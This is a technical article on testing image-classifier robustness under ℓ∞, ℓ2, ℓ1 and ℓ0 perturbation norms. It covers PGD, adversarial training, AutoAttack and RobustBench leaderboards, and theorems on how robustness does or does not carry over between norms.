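# Testing neural-network robustness under different perturbation norms, and what a single-norm test can miss

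## Perturbation norms, budgets and robust accuracy

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, and researchers have known since about 2013 that changing the numbers too slightly for a person to notice can make a network give a wrong answer. They call the altered picture an adversarial example and the difference between it and the original a perturbation. A classifier is robust to the extent that small perturbations leave its answers unchanged.

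Testing robustness requires a definition of a "small" perturbation. The definition usually combines a norm, which is a rule for turning a list of changes into one number, with a budget, which is the largest value of that number an attacker may use. Several norms are in common use, and the smaller of two perturbations under one norm can be the larger under another. A model can therefore do well in a test built on one norm and badly in a test built on a different one.

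### One change, four sizes

A colour image holds three numbers for every pixel, the strengths of red, green and blue. Each number is a coordinate. Image files store these coordinates as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and robustness researchers usually divide them by 255 so that each lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose an attacker alters one pixel of a picture, raising its red value by 0.3, lowering its blue value by 0.4 and leaving the green alone. The perturbation, written δ, is (0.3, 0, −0.4) at that pixel and zero everywhere else. Its size depends on the norm:

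- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, here 0.4.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- The ℓ0 "norm" is the number of places changed, whatever the size of the change: 2 if one counts coordinates, 1 if one counts pixels.

The ℓ0 "norm" is in quotation marks because it is not a norm in the mathematical sense. It counts the entries that a perturbation changes. Doubling the perturbation should double its norm, but this count stays the same.

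Comparing a second perturbation with the first shows how the norms differ. Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, so it has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 coordinates. In the second perturbation, the attacker changes every coordinate by 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps.

| Measure | One pixel changed by (0.3, 0, −0.4) | All 3,072 coordinates changed by 8/255 |
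|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 1.74 |
| ℓ1 | 0.7 | 96.4 |
| ℓ0, coordinates | 2 | 3,072 |
| ℓ0, pixels | 1 | 1,024 |

The one-pixel change has about thirteen times the ℓ∞ norm of the change spread over the whole image, but less than a third of its ℓ2 norm. A sparse perturbation changes few coordinates, and a dense one changes most of the image. An ℓ∞ budget limits how much each coordinate can change but not how many can change, so it allows dense perturbations with a large total change but only very small sparse ones.

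The change an ℓ2 budget allows per coordinate also depends on image size. Most networks take in images from ImageNet, the other standard collection, at 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 coordinates. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, allows a change of about 2.3 brightness steps per coordinate in a CIFAR-10 image but only a third of a step in an ImageNet image. An ℓ∞ budget allows the same change per coordinate at any image size because it limits each coordinate separately, though an attacker can still change far more coordinates in a larger image.

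An ℓ0 budget can count pixels or coordinates (the individual colour channels of each pixel), so accuracies reported at k = 10 in two papers may come from quite different experiments. In an RGB image, a budget of 10 pixels lets the attacker change up to 30 coordinates. A budget of 10 coordinates lets the attacker change one channel in each of ten pixels, or all three channels in three pixels and one channel in a fourth. Every perturbation that fits the coordinate budget also fits the pixel budget, but not vice versa, so the pixel budget is the harder test at the same k.

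Units cause similar problems in the other norms. Many networks rescale their input before the first layer, typically by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a change of 8/255 in the picture becomes 32/255 after rescaling, so a budget of 8/255 applied after rescaling is four times too small. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) avoids this by running its attacks on pixel values between 0 and 1 and rescaling inside the classifier, where it cannot affect the budget. All budgets from here on use that 0-to-1 scale.

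### Threat models and robust accuracy

A threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make to an input and what the attacker knows about the model. In the white-box case, the attacker knows everything, including the network's weights. In the black-box case, the attacker can only submit images and look at the outputs.

The formal definition in Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, runs as follows. Let x be an image, y its correct class, f the classifier, which gives a score to every class c, and Δ the set of allowed perturbations. An attack on x succeeds if it finds a δ with

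$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \delta \in \Delta .$$

For a norm budget ε, Δ is the set of all perturbations δ whose norm is at most ε. Croce and colleagues took their values of ε from earlier literature, which had chosen them so that no perturbation within the budget should change the picture's true class. Under this assumption, a change in the classifier's answer counts as an error. They also call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness, because an attacker can rotate a picture or shift its colours in a way that looks minor to a person but is a large change in every norm.

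The exact robust accuracy of a model is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in Δ. Nobody can compute this for a network of useful size. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no efficient general method is known, and most computer scientists expect none to exist. Papers instead report the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which no attack tried within the budget changed the model's answer. This figure can overstate the exact one, because an untried perturbation might succeed. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer on a given image. The share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on the exact figure. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget ε, which gives more information than the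 value at a single ε.

Union accuracy is the share of test images that withstand attacks under every norm in a stated list. It can never exceed the lowest single-norm robust accuracy, but it has to be counted image by image because the separate scores don't determine it. For example, if ℓ∞ attacks break images 1 to 4 in a set of ten and ℓ2 attacks break images 3 to 6, robust accuracy is 60% under each norm, but union accuracy is 40% because only images 7 to 10 survive both. If the ℓ2 attacks had also broken images 1 to 4, the separate scores would have been the same, but union accuracy would have been 60%.

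An average over norms would hide this altogether. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, made the same complaint about averages over attacks in an older benchmark, DEEPSEC, and Croce and colleagues repeat it. Counting by image is already common within a single threat model. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes an "ensemble accuracy" that counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly without an attack and under each of four attacks.

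### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Most attacks and defences build on projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses a loss, a number that rises as the network gives the correct class less support. PGD holds the network's weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss, whereas in ordinary training an optimiser adjusts the weights to lower it.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
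2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each coordinate, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and how steeply.
3. Take a step that raises the loss. In the ℓ∞ version every coordinate moves by the same amount α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. In the ℓ2 version the whole image moves a fixed distance along the gradient.
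4. Project back. If the perturbation now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest one that does not. For ℓ∞ this means cutting each coordinate's change off at ±ε, and for ℓ2 it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length ε. Values below 0 or above 1 go back to the edge of the valid range.
5. Repeat from the gradient computation, often 20 or 100 times. Papers write "PGD-20" for twenty steps.

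In symbols, with Π for the projection, one ℓ∞ step is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big).$$

The norm determines both the shape of each step in projected gradient descent (PGD) and the projection that follows, so PGD is a family of attacks, one for each norm. The ℓ∞ version tends to produce dense perturbations because each step moves nearly every coordinate by the full step size α.

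Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of training images, the trainer runs a short PGD attack on the network as it currently stands, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and goes on to the next batch with a slightly changed network and so with slightly different attacks. The goal is to choose weights θ that keep the average worst-case loss low:

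$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y).$$

Because that formula depends on Δ, anyone who trains a model this way must choose a norm and a budget before training starts, and the network trains only on attacks from the chosen set.

Robust models are generally less accurate on clean images than conventionally trained ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with conventional ones. The 98 models in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ group average 87.49% on clean images, about 7.6 percentage points below conventional networks of the same or a closely related architecture and 12 points below the best conventional model. Their average robust accuracy is 53.44%. The 20 models in the ℓ2 group have a smaller gap to matched architectures, 3.5 points, and a higher robust accuracy, 76.36%.

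Bunzel attributes the smaller ℓ2 gap to a weaker threat, since the ℓ2 budget is 0.5 and the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. The table above supports this for dense changes, where a perturbation that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. The comparison reverses for sparse changes, where the one-pixel perturbation fits the ℓ2 budget exactly but exceeds the ℓ∞ budget thirteenfold. Neither attacker's set of allowed perturbations contains the other's, so a robust accuracy of 76% in ℓ2 does not make a model more robust than one with 53% in ℓ∞.

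### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can check, but a failed attack does not prove that none exists within the budget, because the attack may have searched badly. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower it.

The documentation that Croce and colleagues supply with their software has a small example. It takes 50 CIFAR-10 images and one adversarially trained network, which classifies 46 of them correctly when nobody interferes. An off-the-shelf PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 leaves 29 standing, a robust accuracy of 58%. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size leaves 27, and the same version with a different loss breaks one more, for a final 52%. The network was the same throughout. At least three of the images that the first attack had failed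 to break had adversarial examples all along. (The sample is tiny, of course. Over the full test set the network scores 59.53% under a stronger set of attacks.)

A gap of six points comes from ordinary weakness in the attack, but gradient masking can produce a much larger one. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead the attack, so that it fails even though an adversarial input exists. For instance, a defence may round its inputs to a few levels, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere and leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Adversarial inputs still exist, and an attack that doesn't use gradients may well find them. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) list masking and badly tuned attack settings among the frequent pitfalls in evaluating defences, and note that others later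 broke many promising defences.

Knowing the weights should help an attacker, so a black-box attack that outperforms the white-box ones suggests that the gradients are misleading. Croce and colleagues found this in a network whose layers keep only their strongest activations and set the rest to zero. A black-box attack lowered its robust accuracy to 18.50%, more than ten points below the result of the gradient attacks. Rerunning the black-box attack from 30 random starting points instead of one lowered it to 7.40%.

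### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that a defence's published score would no longer depend on how skilfully or how hard its developers had attacked it. AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble of four attacks, and the user sets only the norm and the budget.

Two members are versions of the self-adjusting PGD just mentioned, known as APGD. One maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss. A network can weaken this attack by multiplying all its class scores by a large constant, which shrinks the gradient almost to zero without changing any predictions. The other APGD attack therefore uses the difference of logits ratio, which is the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class, divided by another difference between class scores so that the constant cancels. The third member, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes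 the prediction instead of working within a fixed budget. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that alters square patches of the image and keeps changes that bring the network closer to an error. It uses no gradients, so it serves as a check for gradient masking.

The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. According to Croce and colleagues, the ensemble found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for almost every model they re-tested. For one well-known model from 2020, robust accuracy fell from the reported 58% to 53.42%.

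For models without masked gradients, the later attacks in AutoAttack often add little. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), which studies adversarial training that needs less compute but still uses the 8/255 budget, found that FAB and Square broke nothing that APGD had not already broken. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB for much the same reason and tests on a quarter of the images. Its scores are only about half a point above the public ones. Results reported "under AutoAttack" therefore do not always come from the same procedure.

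AutoAttack is also a fixed set of four attacks. A defence can withstand all four and still fail against an adaptive attack, one designed for that particular defence.

### RobustBench and its coverage in 2026

RobustBench is the public leaderboard that grew out of AutoAttack. Its maintainers re-run the evaluation themselves, accept outside attacks that lower a score, and rank models by the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced. To keep a standard test meaningful, they exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, contain random components or solve an optimisation problem for each prediction. Croce and colleagues judge that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

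RobustBench's leaderboards for norm-bounded perturbations cover ℓ∞ at 8/255 and ℓ2 at 0.5 on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ at 8/255 on CIFAR-100 (images of the same size in a hundred classes), and ℓ∞ at 4/255 on ImageNet. RobustBench began with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 because they are "the most studied settings in the literature". That was a sensible way to start a benchmark, since there were many models to compare, but it is not evidence that real attackers favour these norms.

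In spring 2026 models from three research groups, led by Bartoldson, Wang and Xu, held the top places:

| Board | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Wang and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Wang and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
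| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Xu and colleagues, Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

A conventionally trained network scores 94.78% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% under attack at either CIFAR-10 budget. On the ℓ∞ leaderboard, the best-known early adversarially trained model, published by Madry and colleagues in 2018, has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and the 2021 leader has 66.56%. The current leader, from 2024, was trained with 300 million synthetic images. Progress on the leaderboard seems to have stopped there, since in July 2026 Bunzel found no entry newer than 2024. Four defences near the bottom of the RobustBench list have clean accuracies around 90% and robust accuracies below 2%.

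Some sources name a different CIFAR-10 leader. Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack alone and so puts MeanSparse first, at 75.28%. MeanSparse is an operator added to a trained network, in this case Bartoldson and colleagues', to suppress small variations in its internal features. It appeared to add 1.57 points. But an adaptive attack, which replaced the operator with a smooth stand-in when computing gradients, lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the network without the operator, so the apparent gain came from the choice of test. On the other three leaderboards, the best known figure for MeanSparse is also 2.5 to 3.2 points lower than its AutoAttack score.

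The same question applies to the highest recent claim, from *DIGN* (2026). It reports that a noise-based defence reaches 76.11% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a fairly small network, 29 points more than an established form of adversarial training achieves at the same width. If the defence draws new noise for each prediction, RobustBench's rules exclude the model, and AutoAttack's gradient attacks are known to be unreliable against such randomness. Because the improvement is so large for what the paper calls a lightweight adaptation, the defence needs testing with an adaptive attack before anyone compares its result with 73.71%.

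RobustBench also has leaderboards for common corruptions such as fog, blur and sensor noise. These involve no attacker, and the score is an average over corruption types and severities. Robust accuracy on the norm leaderboards does not reliably predict this score. Adversarial training helps on average over all corruption types, but it can hurt on a particular one. In an example from Croce and colleagues, three ℓ∞-robust networks correctly classify between 22.0% and 38.8% of 1,000 heavily fogged CIFAR-10 images, while a conventional network correctly classifies 74.4%.

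By design, each model on a single-norm leaderboard is tested with attacks in the norm it was trained for. Croce and colleagues consider this a strength and criticise DEEPSEC for testing defences outside their training threat model. Their view is reasonable for comparing training methods, since a team that trained against ℓ∞ attacks made no claim about ℓ1 robustness. But someone deciding whether to deploy a model also needs results for other norms, because an attacker has no reason to keep to the one used in training.

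There is no leaderboard for ℓ1 or ℓ0, and the two CIFAR-10 budgets exclude most sparse changes large enough to see. Turning one black pixel white has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of √3, about 1.73, far outside both budgets. Even changing one colour channel of one pixel from 0 to 1 has an ℓ2 norm of 1, twice the ℓ2 budget. A model can therefore rank first on either CIFAR-10 leaderboard without having been tested against such changes.

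## What geometry and theorems say about robustness across norms

Mathematicians call the set of all perturbations within a norm budget a ball, whatever its shape. In two dimensions, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, the ℓ∞ ball is a square, and the ℓ1 ball is a square standing on one corner. A classifier that withstands every perturbation in one ball also withstands every perturbation in any ball that fits inside it, so some robustness carries over from one norm to another. The amount depends on the number of coordinates and is very small for images.

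### How much of one budget another covers

For a perturbation δ of an input with d coordinates, the norms obey

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2 \le d\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

The three norms on the left are equal when δ changes a single coordinate, and the three expressions on the right are equal when δ changes every coordinate by the same amount.

For CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. The largest perturbations in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 change every coordinate by 8/255, which gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74 and an ℓ1 norm of 96.4. But the largest ℓ1 ball that fits inside this ℓ∞ ball has a radius of only 8/255, or about 0.031. A perturbation that changes a single coordinate by 0.032 has an ℓ1 norm of 0.032 and lies outside the ℓ∞ ball.

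The same reasoning works for the other budgets. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives 12 as the usual ℓ1 budget on CIFAR-10. Each row below assumes robustness at one standard budget and gives the largest ball in each norm that this robustness automatically covers.

| Robust at | Covers in ℓ∞ | Covers in ℓ2 | Covers in ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
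| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1, 12 | 0.004 | 0.217 | 12 |

Robustness at the standard ℓ∞ budget guarantees robustness up to only a sixteenth of the standard ℓ2 budget and less than a 380th of the ℓ1 budget of 12. Robustness at that ℓ1 budget guarantees robustness up to an ℓ∞ budget of about one brightness step.

Changing one coordinate from 0 to 1 exceeds both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 budget, but its ℓ1 norm of 1 is well within the ℓ1 budget. Because no coordinate can change by more than 1, the ℓ1 ball of radius 12 contains every possible change to 12 coordinates, including any change to four whole pixels. There is no comparable bound in the other direction, because shifting the whole picture by one brightness step is tiny in ℓ∞ but has the largest possible ℓ0 count.

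Volume is a poor guide to where adversarial examples lie. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, Croce and Hein (2019) chose an ℓ1 budget of 2 and an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 for CIFAR-10. Most of the ℓ1 ball's volume lies inside the ℓ∞ ball, so a random perturbation from the ℓ1 ball would usually satisfy both budgets. They ran PGD attacks in both norms on conventionally trained networks for four image datasets, and no adversarial example found in one norm satisfied the budget for the other.

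The ℓ∞ attacks were almost certain to exceed the ℓ1 budget, since an ℓ∞ attack that uses its full budget on every coordinate produces an ℓ1 norm of 24, twelve times the ℓ1 budget. The ℓ1 attacks also exceeded the ℓ∞ budget, which is more informative because they could have stayed within it by spreading their total more thinly. All the ℓ2 adversarial examples for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, lay inside the ℓ∞ ball, compared with 16% for CIFAR-10.

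### The distance to a linear boundary

Ball inclusions hold for every classifier, including the worst one imaginable. To find out how robust a particular classifier is in each norm, one has to look at how it uses its input. This is easiest for a linear classifier with two classes, which computes

$$h(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

and answers according to the sign of h(x). The vector w holds one weight per coordinate.

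To change the answer, an attacker has to move w·x by |h(x)|. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the best attack moves every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction, which changes w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With an ℓ1 budget of ε, the best attack spends everything on the coordinate with the largest weight, which changes w·x by ε times that weight. In general the smallest ℓp perturbation that reaches the boundary has size

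$$\frac{|h(x)|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1 .$$

The norm ‖·‖q is called the dual of ‖·‖p. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are duals of each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. The formula follows from Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q‖δ‖p, which holds with equality for some δ of every size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, describes this distance as a normalized margin and treats the norm and the radius as part of what "robust" means.

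Suppose two linear classifiers for CIFAR-10-sized images both give h(x) = 0.05 on some image. One gives a single coordinate weight 1 and ignores the rest. The other averages all 3,072 coordinates, giving each weight 1/3,072.

| Smallest change that flips the answer | Single coordinate | Average of all |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ℓ2 | 0.05 | 2.77 |
| ℓ1 | 0.05 | 153.6 |
| ℓ0, coordinates (values kept between 0 and 1) | 1 | at least 154 |

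Both classifiers pass an ℓ∞ test at 8/255 by the same margin, and no ℓ∞ test at any perturbation size could distinguish them on this image. But a total change of 0.05, all in one coordinate, flips the classifier that uses only that coordinate. Flipping the averaging classifier takes a total change more than three thousand times larger.

Conversely, if both classifiers had an ℓ1 distance of 0.5, the single-coordinate classifier's ℓ∞ distance would be 0.5, while the averaging classifier's would be 0.00016, or about 1/24 of a brightness step. Spreading the weights makes a classifier more robust to sparse changes but more vulnerable to dense ones.

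Many neural networks are linear only in pieces. A network built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, divides the space of possible images into flat-sided regions and computes a linear function plus a constant within each. Croce and Hein obtain the weights for the region around an image from a single forward pass, then apply the dual-norm formula to both the decision boundaries and the region's borders. If the nearest decision boundary is closer than the nearest border, the computed distance to that boundary is exact. If a border is closer, the distance to it is only a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, because the weights change on the other side. The example of the two classifiers therefore applies to a ReLU network within the region, but not necessarily beyond it.

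### Mixing an ℓ1 and an ℓ∞ guarantee

Suppose that a classifier withstands all perturbations in an ℓ1 ball of radius ε1 and all those in an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε∞. Something must follow about the norms in between, and Croce and Hein worked out exactly how much. For an arbitrary classifier, the best available guarantee is the largest ℓp ball inside the union of the two balls. Its radius r is the size of the smallest perturbation that reaches the edge of both balls. That perturbation puts ε∞ on one coordinate and spreads the remaining ε1 − ε∞ evenly over the others, so

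$$r^p = \epsilon_\infty^p + (d-1)\left(\frac{\epsilon_1-\epsilon_\infty}{d-1}\right)^p .$$

With ε1 = 12, ε∞ = 8/255 and d = 3,072, the ℓ2 radius is 0.218, barely larger than the 0.217 that the ℓ1 budget covers by itself and well below the standard 0.5.

A linear classifier does much better. Its boundary is flat, so if it gives the same answer for two perturbed images, it also gives that answer for every image on the line between them. Robustness in both balls therefore extends to their convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of a perturbation from one ball and a perturbation from the other. The largest ℓp ball inside the convex hull has radius

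$$\frac{\epsilon_1}{\left(\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^q\right)^{1/q}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\epsilon_1}{\epsilon_\infty} - \left\lfloor \frac{\epsilon_1}{\epsilon_\infty} \right\rfloor ,$$

where q is again the dual exponent and α is the part of ε1/ε∞ after the decimal point.

The dual norm explains where the formula comes from. Scale the weights so that h(x) = 1. Robustness in the ℓ1 ball then means that no weight exceeds 1/ε1, and robustness in the ℓ∞ ball means that the absolute weights add up to at most 1/ε∞. The linear classifier that is least robust in ℓ2 has the largest ℓ2 norm that these two limits permit, which it reaches by concentrating its weights as far as it can. For the CIFAR-10 budgets, ε1/ε∞ is 382.5. The worst case has 382 coordinates at the maximum weight of 1/12, one coordinate at half that, and the rest at zero. Its ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 12/√382.25,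 or 0.614. (The 2021 paper prints 0.6178 for the same calculation.)

For a linear classifier, robustness at the standard ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets implies robustness at the standard ℓ2 budget, with some room to spare. The convex hull of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls has an ℓ2 radius of approximately √(ε1ε∞), which does not depend on the number of coordinates d, whereas the radius for the union of the balls shrinks as d grows. The hull's advantage is largest when ε1/ε∞ is about √d, where its ℓ2 radius is about 5.3 times that of the union for CIFAR-10 images.

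The theorem requires at least two coordinates and an ε1 between ε∞ and dε∞, here between 0.031 and 96.4. Outside that range, one ball contains the other, so combining them adds nothing. Linearity is the harder assumption to satisfy. For a ReLU network, Croce and Hein can apply the theorem only with radii that keep both balls inside the linear region around the image, and in an ordinary network these regions can be very small. Their training method therefore pushes both region borders and decision boundaries away from the training images.

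Croce and Hein later tested whether the convex-hull rule describes networks beyond those regions. They briefly retrained the same ℓ∞-trained network with several pairs of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 budgets, ranging from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24. All the pairs give an ℓ2 radius of about 0.62 under the convex-hull rule, but under the union rule the radius ranges from about 0.13 to more than 0.4. The ℓ2 robustness curves, measured with the minimum-norm attack FAB, were similar for all pairs, as the convex-hull rule predicts.

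This is decent evidence that the rule works as a rule of thumb. The evidence is weakened by the fact that all the networks started from the same weights, which already had considerable ℓ2 robustness, and a few epochs of retraining may not have been enough to make them diverge.

### Why ℓ0 needs its own theory

Croce and Hein's result covers every ℓp norm with p of at least 1, which excludes ℓ0. The ℓ0 ball isn't convex, and it is unbounded unless pixel values are limited. With a budget of one coordinate and no such limits, the ball is the union of the coordinate axes, whose convex hull is the whole space. A linear classifier robust to every one-coordinate change of any size would therefore have to give every input the same label.

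Pixel limits make the problem milder. An attacker who may change k coordinates by up to 1 each can move w·x by at most the sum of the k largest absolute weights. An ℓ1 budget of k with the same per-coordinate limit allows the same maximum change, so the two threat models are equivalent for a linear classifier. For other classifiers, robustness to the ℓ1 attacker still implies robustness to the sparse one, but the converse may fail because an ℓ1 adversarial example may change more than k coordinates.

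Two theoretical results on ℓ0 suggest opposite conclusions. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue from geometry that a network with m classes should have targeted adversarial examples, which produce a wrong class chosen by the attacker, at an ℓ0 distance of roughly m. For CIFAR-10, that would mean changing about ten coordinates, regardless of the network's depth. However, their argument assumes that coordinates can take any real value, while pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

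Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022), in *Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, instead study how well the best possible classifier could do. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1, and each of d coordinates equals yμ plus independent noise. They set μ = c/√d, so each coordinate carries very little information about y, but the total stays fixed as d grows. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 and c = 2, the best classifier misclassifies 2.3% of inputs without an attack.

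The attacker may replace k coordinates with any values. A classifier that adds up the evidence from every coordinate fails at k = 1, since one enormous value can outweigh everything else. Delgosha and colleagues' classifier scores how strongly each coordinate supports either label, discards the k highest and k lowest scores, and adds up the rest. Each coordinate carries evidence of order 1/√d, so discarding 2k scores loses little when k is well below √d.

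As d grows, this classifier matches the error rate without an attacker if k grows more slowly than some power of d with exponent below 1/2. If k grows faster than some power of d with exponent above 1/2, the attacker can make the data look almost the same under both labels, and no classifier does better than guessing. *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021), an earlier paper by the same researchers, also found a threshold in the attacker's budget. Its classifier first removes the coordinates that are easiest to exploit and then applies a truncated sum.

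For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, but the theorem doesn't show that an attacker can safely be allowed to change that many coordinates, because it compares growth rates and real pixels are neither independent nor equally informative. It does show that having many coordinates doesn't by itself make a classifier weak against sparse attacks. In this model, a sum that discards extreme values loses almost nothing under attacks that make an unprotected sum fail completely.

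### A data model in which ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robustness conflict

The single-coordinate classifier and the averaging classifier had opposite weaknesses, which suggests combining them. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) describe a classification task in which no combination works. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 features:

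- One strong feature, x0, equals y with probability p0 and −y otherwise.
- The d weak features x1 to xd are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α.

For example, let d = 3,072, α = 2 and p0 = 0.977. Then η is 0.036, and the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.4% of the time. The sign of the sum of the weak features matches it 97.7% of the time, as often as the strong feature does.

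A classifier that uses only x0 is safe against any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1, but an ℓ1 perturbation slightly larger than 1, all of it on x0, flips its answer. Flipping the answer of a classifier that adds up the weak features typically takes an ℓ1 perturbation of around 111. However, shifting each weak feature by 2η, or 0.072, makes inputs of one class look exactly like inputs of the other.

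Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for every classifier on this task, the error rates under ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 2η and ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 2 average at least one half. By that measure, no classifier does better than one that always answers +1.

The proof uses one fixed attack for each norm. The ℓ∞ attack leaves the strong feature x0 unchanged and moves every weak feature by 2η towards the opposite label. The ℓ1 attack leaves the weak features unchanged and flips the sign of x0, an ℓ1 change of size 2. After the ℓ∞ attack, an input with label +1 has a strong feature that still points to +1 and weak features that now point to −1. An input with label −1 looks the same after the ℓ1 attack, because its strong feature now points to +1 and its weak features still point to −1. The two kinds of attacked input have identical distributions but opposite correct labels.

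Let p₊₋ be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on such an input, and p₋₊ the probability that it answers +1 when the strong feature points to −1 and the weak features to +1. Its accuracies under the two attacks are

$$A_\infty = \tfrac12\,(1 + p_{+-} - p_{-+}), \qquad A_1 = \tfrac12\,(1 + p_{-+} - p_{+-}),$$

and they add up to 1. The best possible attacks can only lower them. Hence a classifier with 97.7% robust accuracy in ℓ∞ can have at most 2.3% in ℓ1, and union accuracy can never exceed 50%.

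The argument extends to other pairs of dual norms, such as ℓ1.5 and ℓ3, because as d grows, flipping all the weak features takes a larger perturbation in one norm and a smaller one in its dual. It doesn't apply to ℓ2, where the required size stays constant. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar conflict between robustness to ℓ∞ noise and robustness to small rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. With at least 200 weak features and shifts of up to three pixels, a separate classifier for each attack can keep its error below 10%, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks.

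### How much depends on the budgets

The proof needs an ℓ∞ attack strong enough to turn the weak features into a perfect imitation of the other class. In an appendix to the full version of the paper, Tramèr and Boneh lower the ℓ∞ budget from 2η to 1.5η and raise the ℓ1 budget from 2 to 3. With α = 2, a classifier now exists whose error under the union of the two attacks is at most 35%. It takes the sign of

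$$3\,\mathrm{sign}(x_0) + \frac{2}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i .$$

The classifier follows the weak features when their combined evidence exceeds 3 and the strong feature otherwise. Without an attack, the weak evidence averages 4 in favour of the correct label. An ℓ∞ attack can reduce it to −2, which is too weak to outweigh an intact x0. An ℓ1 attack can flip x0 but barely changes the weak evidence, which then usually determines the prediction. Taking the sign of x0 is essential because it limits the damage an attacker can do by changing x0.

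An attacker who mixes the two norms defeats every classifier, including this one. The attacker can use two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to move the average of each weak feature to zero and a third of the ℓ1 budget to set x0 to zero, after which nothing in the input depends on the label. This mixed perturbation lies in the convex hull of the two balls but in neither ball, so the example also shows a limit of Croce and Hein's rule. A linear classifier that is robust in both balls is also robust in their convex hull, but a non-linear one may not be.

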